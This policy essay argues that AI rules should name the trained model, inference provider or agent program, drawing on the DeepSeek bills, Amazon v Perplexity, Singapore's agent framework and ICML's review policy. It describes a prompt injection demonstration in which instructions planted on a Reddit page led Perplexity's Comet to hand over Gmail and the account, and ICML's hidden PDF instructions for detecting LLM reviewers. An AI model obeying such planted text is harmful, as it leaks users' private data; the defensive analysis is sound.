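Representatives Darin LaHood and Josh Gottheimer introduced a bill in February 2025 to remove DeepSeek from US government devices. U.S. Congress' *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025) covers "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" that High Flyer, or a company it owns, develops or provides. High Flyer is the hedge fund behind DeepSeek. Congress Docket's *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025) shows no action on the bill after the day it was introduced.

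On the most natural reading, this definition covers the app but not DeepSeek's weights on Amazon's servers, which fits a concern about data. It is unclear whether the definition covers DeepSeek's API, which is neither the app nor clearly its successor. An official could send a confidential memo to DeepSeek through another company's writing tool that uses the API, without installing DeepSeek's app. If the bill is meant to keep data away from DeepSeek, it should cover any service that sends prompts to the company.

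Italy's data protection authority also acted against the app, blocking it to protect users' data. A bill from Senator Josh Hawley went much further. According to PBS, it would have barred the import or export of any AI technology from China. That would have covered the app, the API and the weights, even when an American company runs the weights for a task with no political content and no Chinese access to the data.

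The House chairs' report mainly targets the model. One of its 12 recommendations is to bar models developed in China from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). A rule about the model is the right way to address slanted answers and hidden flaws, because running the model on American servers removes neither. But the ban would not stop a contractor from sending federal data to an American open-weight model on a server in China. Preventing that requires a rule about who runs the model and where.

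A ban on Chinese-developed models also has to specify whether it covers models adapted from them. Anysphere, the company behind the coding assistant Cursor, built its model Composer 2 on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base. The chairs argue that adapted models carry "the original model's training and behavior", which suggests that they would count Composer 2 as Chinese. How much of the original behaviour survives further training has to be tested, and the answer may be different for slant than for hidden flaws.

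The chairs also fear dependence on Chinese models, which they compare to the Huawei network equipment that Congress later paid to replace. American hosting protects a company from a sudden cut-off, but the company may still rely on Chinese developers for the next version. The evidence for the comparison is mixed. DoorDash, the delivery company, told the investigators that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, although one that was part of a larger system could take up to six months. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing.

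### Most users see a single product

An Airbnb guest who writes to the company's assistant does not see that a customised version of Alibaba's Qwen produces the answers, or that it runs on servers in the United States. The House chairs say that most Americans encounter AI every day without knowing it. To these people, distinguishing the model from its provider may seem useless. Any government employee can follow the instruction "do not install DeepSeek", but most would have to ask the IT department how to follow "do not use an inference provider subject to Chinese law".

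But the rule does not have to apply to the person who uses the product. Airbnb knew which model it was using and where it ran, and told the investigators. A rule can require the company or agency that buys a service to find this out, and the seller to answer. Without such a duty, customers would have to rely on statistical tests like those of Gao, Liang and Guestrin, which can show that something has changed but often not what changed.

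The House chairs propose an "AI bill of materials" to help buyers identify the models in a product and trace their origins. If the list includes only models, a buyer will learn that the Airbnb assistant uses Qwen but not whether Alibaba receives the messages. To show that, the list would also have to name the company that runs each model and the country where it runs.

This works less well when people choose their own tools. A freelancer or a junior official cannot demand documents from every supplier. A short list of permitted and forbidden products is more practical for them, as long as someone with access to the details keeps it up to date. That person still has to know why DeepSeek's app is forbidden in order to decide whether an American service running DeepSeek's weights should be too.

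## The client-side agent: the program that acts for the user

An office that forbids DeepSeek's app and buys access to the same model from an American host has chosen who receives its prompts, but it still needs to decide what data they may include. If the assistant program on an employee's laptop opens a folder of salary records while looking for a spreadsheet, that program puts the records into the prompt.

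The client-side agent is the program that acts for the user, and it works in a loop. Suppose someone asks an assistant in a web browser to find printer ink for under $30.

1. The program collects context: the request, its standing instructions, and the text or a picture of the current page.
2. It sends all this to a model, usually on an inference provider's servers.
3. It parses the reply. The model returns text, and the program looks for a tool request in an agreed format, such as "click" followed by the position of a button.
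4. It checks the request against its permissions, then allows it, asks the user or refuses. It might allow a click on a product but hold a click on "buy now" for approval.
5. It runs the tool, here by making the browser click.
6. It adds the result to the context and starts again. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool request, when the user stops it, or when the program reaches a limit on steps or cost.

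Apart from step 2, this is mostly ordinary software, although some programs, such as Claude Code in its automatic mode, use a second model in step 4.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, uses "agent" for the model and the program together and calls the model the agent's "brain". The sentence "the agent deleted the file" may then be true, but a reader can't tell from it whether the model requested a deletion nobody wanted, the program failed to check the request, or both.

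A plain chat window only sends what the user typed and displays the reply. Steps 4 and 5 never happen, so it is not an agent program. When a chat service searches the web or runs code, a program does run the loop, but usually on the company's servers. The user cannot inspect that program, and closing the laptop may not stop it. It also connects to websites from the company's data centre instead of the user's computer, which can matter in court.

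### What the agent program decides

| Decision | Why the model and the inference provider cannot make it |
|---|---|
| Which files leave the machine | The provider sees a file only after the program has sent it |
| Which commands run without approval | The model can request a command but cannot run it |
| Which accounts are within reach | The user's logins are on the user's side |
| Which service and model to call | The program's settings hold the address and the model's name |
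| What the local log records | The provider can log a request for a command, but may never learn whether it ran |

The third decision is whether the agent program can use the user's passwords and cookies (the small files that keep people logged in). Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a former Mozilla employee, explains why this matters for browsers. Without them, the program might as well be running on a stranger's computer, but if it has them all, a website cannot easily distinguish it from the user. The program can use these secrets without sending them to the model.

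A program with access to someone's accounts can do a lot of damage if an outsider steers it. In a prompt injection attack, the outsider hides instructions in material that the model will read. Models process the user's request and a web page as a single stream of tokens and do not reliably tell the two apart. Brave, a browser company, demonstrated such an attack on Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity. In the demonstration, a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page. Instructions planted in the page led the browser to hand over email from the user's Gmail, and the attacker took over the user's Perplexity account.

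No complete defence against malicious text exists on the model's side, but the maker of an agent program can limit the damage, for example by separating the session that reads Reddit from the one logged in to Gmail. Separating sessions does not help when the malicious text is on the site where the user wants to act, such as in a product photo on a shopping page.

Where a safeguard is implemented also matters. A company can write "always ask before deleting a file" in the instructions sent to the model, or write code that blocks every deletion until a person approves it. The model may ignore the written instruction, particularly after a long session or an attack. For OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that people control through chat apps, IMDA recommends enforcing human approval through system-level controls where possible, because guardrails in the prompt may be bypassed or "forgotten".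 If a workplace rule says only that "AI must ask before deleting files", a supplier could claim to comply just by putting that instruction in a prompt.

### The same model with a different agent program

Researchers can measure the program's effect by giving one model the same tasks through different programs. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, led from Princeton University, publishes scores for pairs of model and program. One of its tests, CORE-Bench, requires each pair to reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data.

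Sayash Kapoor, one of the project's leaders, reported in *CORE-Bench is solved* (2025) that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the project's own agent program and 78% with Claude Code. The test has 45 tasks, so the 36-point gap is about 16 tasks, too many to attribute to chance. When the researchers checked the results by hand and corrected grading errors, the score with Claude Code rose to 95%, so almost a third of the total improvement came from correcting the grading.

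LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agent programs, ran a similar experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. In *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (2026), it kept the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, and changed the instructions, the tools and the steps around each model call. For example, the program now prompted the model to check its work before finishing. With these changes, the score rose from 52.8% to 66.5%. LangChain found its improvements by studying failures on the same benchmark, so some of the gain may not carry over to other work.

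Changing the program does not always help. In the experiment by Ben Sghaier and colleagues, later releases of Qwen Code used far more tokens without fixing significantly more bugs.

These experiments cannot show how much of a success is due to the model and how much to the program, because the model would score zero without a program to carry out its tool requests, and so would the program without a model. The best program for one model may also be a poor choice for another. Anthropic makes both Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Code, so it can fit each to the other, an advantage the Princeton program did not have. Reports of scores or bugs should therefore name both the model and the program, as the Linux kernel's tag for AI-assisted contributions does.

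The scores are also weak evidence of privacy or safety. Two programs could complete the same 70 tasks while one sent the provider only the relevant files and the other sent the whole project. That difference matters more than the score for a rule about confidential data.

### Amazon v Perplexity

Perplexity's optional Comet assistant can shop on Amazon from inside a customer's account. According to a letter from Amazon (2025), the company noticed in early August 2025 that the assistant was in its store, identifying itself as Google Chrome, and asked Perplexity to make it act openly. Perplexity refused. Amazon then blocked the assistant, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version that bypassed the block. Amazon sued in November.

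Amazon's main claim relies on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law from 1986. It applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation. Customers may access their own accounts, but Amazon had told Perplexity to stay out. The case therefore depends on whether the assistant is the customer's tool or Perplexity's program using the customer's password.

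Amazon argues that an automated program in a private account puts customers at risk, notably through prompt injection, and that a shop is entitled to know who is inside. It also objects that Perplexity's servers receive data from those accounts. A 2016 ruling, *Facebook v Power Ventures*, seemed to support Amazon. Power Ventures had acted inside Facebook accounts with the users' permission, but the court held it liable because it continued after Facebook told it to stop. At a hearing in June 2026, Stockopedia reported, Judge Eric Tung suggested that Comet could be seen as the user giving Perplexity the key and Perplexity then entering Amazon's computers.

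Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted an "alarming expansion" of a law that Congress had aimed at "breaking and entering", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026). Perplexity says its assistant differs from bots that copy websites in bulk because it uses the user's login and acts only at the user's request. It also accuses Amazon of protecting its advertising. Educated Guesswork finds that motive plausible. Sellers pay Amazon to show their products high on the page, and an assistant can ignore those placements and rank products by what the customer wants.

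The dispute over the Chrome label is less clear-cut than Amazon makes it sound. Browsers have long borrowed each other's names because some websites disable features for browsers they do not recognise, and Chrome's own label includes "Mozilla" and "Safari". That is a good reason for a new browser to resemble Chrome, but a weaker one for hiding when software has taken over from the person, which is what Amazon wanted to know. Still, a label that identified the assistant would have let Amazon block it, so Perplexity could not have complied without risking the feature.

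Perplexity's publicity fits poorly with its defence. *Amazon Threatens Perplexity Over AI Shopping Assistant*, from aicentral, quotes the company as saying that software used to be "a tool, like a wrench in the hands of the user", but is now also becoming "labor: an assistant, an employee, an agent". A shop has a stronger case for turning away another company's employee than for objecting to a tool the customer uses.

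The trial judge, Maxine Chesney, sided with Amazon on 9 March 2026. She found "strong evidence" of a violation, barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had collected, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit suspended her order later that month and overturned it on 4 August.

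The assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. The user's browser then contacts Amazon. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the appeals court concluded that the user accesses Amazon, because Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for shopping with an assistant. The digital-rights group EFF, which had argued for this result, considers it legally and technically correct.

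The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person", but that alone could not settle the matter, because the law's "whoever" includes companies, and a company can break in with a tool. The ruling rested mainly on whose machines contacted Amazon. If Perplexity ran the whole browser in its own data centre, the customer could type the same request and receive the same ink, but Perplexity's machines would contact Amazon. The ruling leaves open whether that would be unlawful.

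A test based on the connection is fairly easy to apply but a poor guide to control. Perplexity's servers already work out how to navigate the store, whichever machine sends the click. The law professor Eric Goldman expects courts to examine more closely what the makers of such software do to help their users (comment on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). If a maker crosses some "undefined and currently invisible line", a court may treat the maker as the one acting.

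The decision is preliminary and covers only the anti-hacking claims, on the facts then before the court. The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They also left Amazon free to restrict its customers through its terms of service. If the user is the one who accesses the store, the user may also be the one breaking those terms when an agent does something they prohibit.

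On 10 September the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop the assistant (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Evidence that those servers had contacted Amazon directly would undermine the main reason for the August ruling.

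Amazon also began blocking Muse, an assistant from Meta. Amazon customers now see a message saying that access by "an unauthorized AI agent" violates conditions they have agreed to. The message addresses the customer, but Amazon's complaints concern choices Meta made. For example, Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store login details. Meta says that Muse stores these details securely and cannot see passwords.

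### Singapore's list of parts

Singapore's framework is meant to help organisations manage agents before something goes wrong, whereas the Ninth Circuit had to decide who accessed a computer. The government launched the framework in January 2026, and IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out.

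The framework divides an agent into eight components: the model, instructions, memory, planning and reasoning, tools, protocols (shared formats for communicating with tools and other agents), controls, and logging and monitoring. The model does the planning and reasoning. The other six belong mostly to the agent program or to systems connected to it. IMDA added controls and logging, which restrain the agent, to this list of core components only in the May revision.

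IMDA also distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy, which people often confuse. Action-space is the range of things an agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how far it can decide for itself how to reach a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how often a person has to approve its actions. A program that may read any file without asking but change none has a small action-space and considerable autonomy. One that can edit files and browse the web, but needs approval at each step, has a large action-space and little autonomy. Either could be called a "highly capable AI agent", though the read-only program is more likely to leak a document and the editing program is more likely to damage one.

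Most of the duties fall on the organisation that deploys the agent, whether it built the agent or bought it. The organisation should restrict the agent's access, test it before deployment, monitor it afterwards and require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. It should agree with its suppliers on who is responsible for what. It should also tell users what the agent can do, which data it can reach and what they themselves are responsible for.

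In one of the framework's case studies, Dayos, an automation company, sorted its internal IT requests by how serious a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem, but an engineer must approve the repair. It does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos sells the platform behind this agent, so the case is better evidence that a company can set such limits than that the limits prevent accidents.

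The list of components has no entry for the inference provider. A company could work through all eight components without asking who receives its prompts. A separate table of risk factors partly fills this gap, with a warning that organisations may have limited visibility and control when an outside party supplies or operates the agent.

The framework also assumes that an organisation stands between the agent and the user. Someone who installs Comet at home has no IT department to restrict its access, so the limits depend on the maker's default settings and that person's own choices.

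### Tab-completion and spellcheckers

In his message to Debian, Nussbaum described the agent as a "client-side tool that interacts with the codebase". Taken literally, this description includes any text editor. The definition used here is narrower because it also requires the program to call a trained model and act on the reply, but some everyday software is still borderline.

A tab-completion program sends the text around the cursor to a model while the user types, shows a suggested continuation in grey, and inserts it if the user presses Tab. Few people would call it an agent. It is at most a minimal agent program, because it has only one kind of action, the user approves each insertion, and it does not use the result of one step to choose another.

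Whether tab-completion should count as an AI agent depends on the rule's purpose. If an employer wants a person to approve every change to its code, tab-completion already meets the requirement. But if the employer wants to keep the code away from outside companies, tab-completion can be harder to police than a coding assistant, because it may send text every few seconds without anyone asking it a question. A programmer who has used the feature for years could honestly report using no AI agent. A rule such as "Do not use software that sends our code to an outside model" would be clearer, and would still permit a completion model that runs on the programmer's own machine.

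A traditional spellchecker compares each word with a list and suggests similar words. It is not an agent program because it does not call a trained model. The same is true of autocorrect, even though it acts more freely than tab-completion by changing "teh" to "the" without asking. Some newer writing tools underline mistakes in much the same way but send whole sentences to a language model on a server. A policy that bans "AI" but exempts "spellcheckers" could therefore let a confidential document reach an inference provider one sentence at a time.

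## The argument for naming the part, premise by premise

A workplace that bans "AI" but exempts spellcheckers can end up sending confidential text to an inference provider. People who want rules to name the model, the inference provider or the agent program consider such failures predictable. Their case has four premises:

1. The concerns behind AI rules arise at different parts of the technology.
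2. Different people control those parts.
3. A rule works only if its addressee, the person or organisation that has to obey it, can comply and somebody can check.
4. The word "AI" leaves both the part and the addressee open, so a rule with nothing narrower in it covers too much, too little, or different things for different readers.

So a rule should name the part it regulates.

This argument is about drafting, so someone who wants strict rules can accept it as easily as someone who wants hardly any. But its premises show only that "AI" is often too broad, not that rules should name the part. A drafter could fix the problem by naming a use, a risk or a company instead.

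### Six concerns and three parts

| Concern | Trained model | Inference provider | Client-side agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer chose it, and nobody downstream can change that choice | May keep prompts and use them to train later models | Selects the files that go into those prompts |
| Confidentiality | May have memorised private text | Receives every prompt and decides how long to keep it | Can open private files and contact other websites |
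| Energy | Training takes a lot once, and a larger model usually needs more per answer | Runs the calculations and chooses the hardware | Determines how many requests a job takes |
| Output quality | Sets much of what is possible | Can lower it with rounded weights or wrong settings | Chooses the context and can run checks |
| Unwanted actions | May request a harmful action | Can filter the request, but does not control the user's computer | Carries out the action or blocks it |
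| Dependence on one vendor | Customers can get a closed model only on its developer's terms | Can raise prices, drop a model or close an account | May work with only one company's models |
| **Who controls the part** | The model developer | Whoever runs the model | The program's maker, and the user through settings and permissions |

Premise 1 is wrong if it means that each of these concerns belongs to only one part. For example, the developer uses a large amount of energy once, to train the model, and the provider uses a little for every answer, while the agent program determines how many answers a job takes. Steinbrueck (2026), in *Talking about 'AI'*, notes that agents often run in a loop for hours or days. Later releases of Qwen Code used nearly twice as many tokens on the same tasks, which probably increased the electricity needed to run the model even though the weights had not changed.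 A law that made "AI companies" report their energy use might get a training figure from one company and a per-request figure from another, and neither figure would show how many of the requests were necessary.

Premise 1 is easier to defend if it says that each concern involves separate questions about different parts. Whether the model was trained on pirated books is a question for the developer, and whether a user's prompt will end up in the next model's training data is a question for the provider. Steinbrueck points out that companies choose whether to store prompts and train on them, and that language models don't require either.

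The same applies to dependence. A company that buys assistants from three vendors to avoid relying on a single vendor may find that all three assistants run the same developer's model.

The word "safety" is similarly ambiguous. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts two traditions. Safety engineers usually assess a system where people will use it, which the paper calls "downstream" safety. For a self-driving car, they consider road layout, speed limits and weather. Work on the most advanced models is mostly "upstream". Researchers ask whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, regardless of which product uses it. A duty to "make AI safe" could refer to either kind of work, and different people would have to do each.

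Some rules concern only a result, regardless of the tool that produced it. A ban on insurers charging people more because of their ethnic origin applies whether a clerk, a spreadsheet or a language model set the price. Nussbaum's tool-neutral draft for Debian follows similar reasoning. Schuett (2023), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, quotes the legal scholars Casey and Lemley on self-driving cars: "What we actually need are rules that regulate unsafe driving behavior."

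This objection is right about such rules, which need neither the name of a part nor the word "AI". But a rule about results helps only if somebody notices the bad result and can still correct it. An insurer can refund an unfair premium, but a law firm cannot recall a leaked contract. So people also write rules about tools in advance, and those rules have to identify the tool.

A more serious objection is that technology-neutral rules last longer, because concerns can move from one part to another. California's bill SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that rules tied to the scale of training were appealing because regulators could see who was buying the necessary chips and energy, and could roughly predict how capable the model would be.

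The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. In the same month OpenAI released o1, a model that gives better answers when it uses more computation to answer a question, so part of what made a model powerful had moved from training to inference. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that the smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at mathematics and programming but would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold.

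In that case, a number and an assumption about how developers build models became outdated. The phrase "whoever runs the model" described the same companies before and after o1. Sun and colleagues recommend that legal definitions describe what a thing does, because how it works changes faster than what it does. A drafter can define all three parts that way. The provider, for example, can be whoever receives the prompts and returns the model's output.

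A rule can also be broad about the method but exact about who has to act, as in "inference providers must keep prompts confidential." Such a rule is compatible with the advice in *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) that governments should start with broad principles for the most advanced AI, because the risks are poorly understood, and become more specific later.

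Even the distinctions between roles may not last, because the line between developing a model and running it will blur if models start to learn continuously while people use them. Sun and colleagues accept that lawmakers should revise or abandon a boundary once it no longer matches real differences in control. This possibility is a reason to review such rules regularly, but only a weak reason to avoid naming parts today.

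One objection to premise 2 is that a single firm often supplies every part. When Anthropic supplies all of Claude Code, every duty falls on Anthropic whichever part the rule names. A contract with a single supplier would hardly need more than a sentence making that supplier responsible for the whole product. A general rule needs more, because customers can split the parts between companies by changing settings. Even a single firm needs to know what it must do to comply, since deleting stored prompts is a very different job from retraining a model.

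### "AI may not be used on confidential documents"

Suppose a law firm gives its staff this rule to keep clients' information away from outsiders. A lawyer at the firm wants a summary of an unsigned merger agreement.

The firm's ban works as intended when it stops the lawyer from pasting the agreement into a cloud chatbot through a personal account. The provider would receive the whole text, might keep it for weeks or years and, depending on the settings, might train on it.

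Suppose the firm has a contract that forbids the provider to retain prompts. The firm still has to send the provider the agreement it wants summarized, and the provider's machines hold it in memory during the calculation. The firm has to trust the provider to delete it afterwards. But many firms already trust outside companies with their email and document storage on similar terms. If this firm keeps the agreement in another company's cloud, it is hard to see why a comparable contract would not be acceptable for a summary. Some clients may still insist that no other company receives their documents for any purpose.

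If the model runs on the lawyer's own laptop with no network connection, no outsider receives anything, so the ban prevents a harmless summary. A colleague who agrees on the rule's wording might disagree about its purpose and defend it because models invent clauses. That concern is about output quality, and it would apply just as much to public documents.

The firm might respond by exempting "local AI". Suppose a lawyer then installs an agent program that runs a model on the laptop but can also search the web. The program searches for the target company's name together with the word "acquisition", which reveals nonpublic information to the search company. Hidden instructions on a web page could even get the program to send out the agreement itself. The exemption covers this arrangement because the model is local, although the leak happens through the agent program.

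A better rule might read: "Do not put confidential text into any outside service unless we have a contract with it that forbids retention and training. Do not give a program that can read confidential folders access to the web." This is several times as long as the original rule. The first sentence does not mention AI, and it also covers translation websites and online PDF converters, which can leak a document just as easily. The second restricts the agent program whether or not the model is local.

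The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) tells judges in England and Wales not to enter private or confidential information into a "public AI chatbot", and to treat anything they do enter as published to all the world. Judges also have Microsoft's Copilot Chat on their official devices. According to the Law Gazette, the guidance says that what they enter there "remains secure and private" as long as they are logged into their official accounts. Copilot Chat is also a chatbot, so the guidance depends on which service and account a judge uses. It makes that distinction mainly through the word "public", which a judge with a paid personal subscription could read as either including or excluding that subscription.

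### Compliance and checking

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where researchers review one another's unpublished papers, tried both a broad ban and a narrower rule in 2026. Under its Policy A, reviewers could not use large language models (LLMs) at all, apart from inadvertent use through tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. Policy B let reviewers put papers into "privacy-compliant" tools, which ICML defined as tools that do not train on logged data and that limit how long they keep it. These included models that reviewers ran themselves. The organisers admitted that the definition was an "oversimplification".

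Policy B fits premise 4 more closely, but Policy A was easier to check. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers hid an instruction in each paper's PDF telling any LLM that read it to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was below one in ten billion. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most of the leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

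The organisers flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people who had agreed not to use LLMs. They rejected 497 papers that some of these reviewers had submitted. A person checked every flagged review, and the organisers put the probability of even one false accusation at 0.0001. But the method was easy to defeat, and Agarwal and colleagues say it may have caught only the most careless cases, in which someone gave the PDF to a model and pasted the answer into the review.

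The hidden phrases could reveal that a model had read the paper, but not whether the model ran on a reviewer's laptop or on a server that kept a copy. The organisers could therefore enforce "no LLMs" but had no comparable way to enforce "only services that limit retention". Premise 3 can favour the broader rule when the rule applies to thousands of people whose accounts nobody can inspect. A law firm is better able to enforce a narrower rule because it can buy the service, read the contract and block other services on its network.

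Precise rules may also invite evasion. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some developers to keep their models just under any computing threshold. Schuett and colleagues warn that specific rules can lead to box-ticking, where a company follows the text but ignores its purpose. A list of forbidden products is especially easy to get around, because a vendor can rename a chatbot a "writing assistant".

If a rule defines a part by its role, renaming a product doesn't avoid the rule, because a writing assistant that sends text to an outside model still does so under a new name. Other loopholes can remain, even if nobody intends to evade anything. A rule about "software on the user's computer" would miss the web version of Claude Code, where the program runs on Anthropic's machines. It would be safer to regulate whoever operates the program that carries out the model's requests, wherever it runs.

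The broad term "AI" leaves a loophole too, because a vendor can deny that its product is AI. The way people use the term makes that denial easier. Schuett quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy's complaint that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more".

But ordinary readers need familiar words. Most employees don't know what an inference provider is, and they may ignore a policy they can't understand. Steinbrueck wants a "middle ground" between calling everything AI and treating every system as a separate case. "Public chatbot" and "a program that can change your files" are easy to understand and narrower than "AI". A firm can also put "AI" in the title of its policy, where people will search for it, and use narrower terms for the duties.

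The term's familiarity can also mislead people. Schuett considers it debatable whether existing definitions of AI are understandable, partly because films encourage people to imagine something human. An employee who pictures a talking robot may not realise that the grey suggested text in an email window comes from a model on a server.

### Other ways to narrow a rule

Schuett agrees that lawmakers should not use "AI" to define what a regulation covers, but he would replace it with the causes of the risk. He sets six requirements for a legal definition: it should not cover too much, should not cover too little, and should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible enough to survive technical change. Existing definitions of AI fail the first three and clearly meet only the requirement of flexibility.

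He then applies the same requirements to definitions based on a technical method, an application or a capability. Those based on an application do best, although he thinks they miss some risks and may need updating as new uses appear. None of the three meets every requirement, so he recommends combining them. His example is a regulation on "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning". Supervised learning means training on examples that come with the right answers.

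Schuett anticipates the reply that courts handle vague words all the time. He answers that vagueness is a matter of degree, that "AI" is an extreme case, and that leaving the definition to judges only changes who has to solve the problem. He also argues that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act used its definition of AI as an "empty shell", because its lists of techniques and high-risk uses determined what it covered.

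Schuett's example is much clearer than "AI" about which systems the regulation covers, but it doesn't identify who has to comply. It could be the company that trained the model, the one that runs it, or the police force that searches for faces. Schuett deliberately leaves that question aside as deserving its own paper. Naming the part helps to answer it, so the two proposals complement each other. He also compares an assistant that reminds people of birthdays with one that can buy things. The same model could power both, but their risks differ because only one program has permission to spend money. Whoever sets that permission is a natural addressee for the rule.

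Williams and Winters (2025) wrote *Specific Terms for Specific Risks* for two American advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Consumer Federation of America. The paper lists things that people call AI, including ChatGPT, number-plate readers, spam filters and the fingerprint sensor on an iPhone. Williams and Winters argue that nobody would apply the same rules to children's bicycles and commercial airplanes just because both are vehicles.

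Their main worry is that legislators treat a bill about "AI" as a referendum on technological progress and fear blocking a cure for cancer, which suits companies that would rather regulate themselves. This is plausible, but they offer no evidence that bills with narrower wording pass more often. They also propose calling the whole category "automated systems", which is more modest but still an umbrella term.

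Williams and Winters want lawmakers to name a type of technology, a setting or a harm. Two of their examples also make it fairly clear who must comply: a criminal law against creating or distributing sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, and a duty on developers of automated decision systems to test for accuracy and bias before anyone uses or buys them. Their third example, a ban on chatbots conducting therapy, leaves this less clear, because a person or company has to comply on the chatbot's behalf. For an app sold as a therapist, that is presumably the app's maker. If a user asks a general chatbot for help with depression, the duty could fall on the model's developer, who can train it to decline, or on the company running the service, which can filter the conversation.

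The vehicle comparison also appears in *AI Snake Oil*, a 2024 book by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Spike (2024) reprints the passage in *Professor Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor Explain AI*. The passage describes a world where people have only the word "vehicle" for cars, bikes and spacecraft. They argue furiously about whether vehicles are good for the environment, and nobody notices that one side means bikes and the other means trucks.

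That argument is a good one for distinguishing a chatbot from a bank's loan software, which are different kinds of AI. The model, the provider and the agent program are parts of a single arrangement, like the engine, the fuel supplier and the driver on one journey. "Trucks must not pollute" is more precise than "vehicles must not pollute", but it doesn't settle whether the manufacturer has to redesign the engine or the driver has to switch it off while parked. The broad word is sometimes the right one, for example when a park's managers want to keep out everything on wheels and ban all vehicles.

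In their essay *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) come closer to the question of parts. They ask how a model could refuse to help with phishing, the use of fake emails to steal passwords. A phishing email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, with a link. The harm is in the page behind the link, which is not in the model's input. To be sure of refusing every phishing email, the model would have to refuse to write emails at all. They conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of dangerous websites.

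They allow exceptions for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children, and for memorised copyrighted text. They also suggest that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to monitor and report misuse. This duty would fall on the inference provider, so it could not cover someone who runs a model at home. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some protections belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. This seems right, and the original essay already concedes much of it by allowing exceptions. The essay's remarks from early 2024 about what models can do have aged, but its point about missing context still holds.

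Another option is to regulate the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, propose rules for firms that spend more than, say, $1 billion a year on developing advanced AI. Such a rule makes clear who must comply, and regulators don't have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. The firm could regularly report any dangerous abilities it has found in anything it is training, storing or running. A rule that applied only once a developer had found something dangerous would give developers a reason not to look.

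A rule for companies can also cover risks that lie outside all three parts. For example, testing the model would not reveal that a firm had failed to protect a secret training method from foreign spies, or had quietly abolished the committee meant to restrain it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the risk that a firm would split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. They reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few firms work at this level that the trick would be obvious. They acknowledge that they have a weaker answer to the possibility that dangerous abilities spread to cheaper models from smaller firms.

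Their proposal is for the largest developers, so it would do little for the law firm with the merger agreement. A small company that hosts an open-weight model could leak the document while spending far less than $1 billion. Koonin (2026), writing for the Hoover Institution, likewise argues that calls for AI regulation mix up domestic use of AI with the global race to develop more capable systems. Rules for companies suit the global race much better than they suit domestic use.

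### Where naming the part is not enough

More than one company can supply or run a part. An adapter may come from a different developer than the model it modifies, and both OpenRouter and the host that runs the model can read a prompt. A rule on confidentiality should therefore cover everyone who receives the prompt, or make the first recipient responsible for the others.

Some dangers come from combining parts. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable agent without dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it. Each might pass its own safety test, but the two together could help someone build a weapon. The local agent program with web access is a less serious example. Running the model locally keeps the agreement on the laptop, and web search is harmless on its own, but together they can leak it. Somebody has to be responsible for the assembled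 product, and the obvious candidate is whoever connected the parts. That may be an office's IT department, or a home user who doesn't know the combination is risky.

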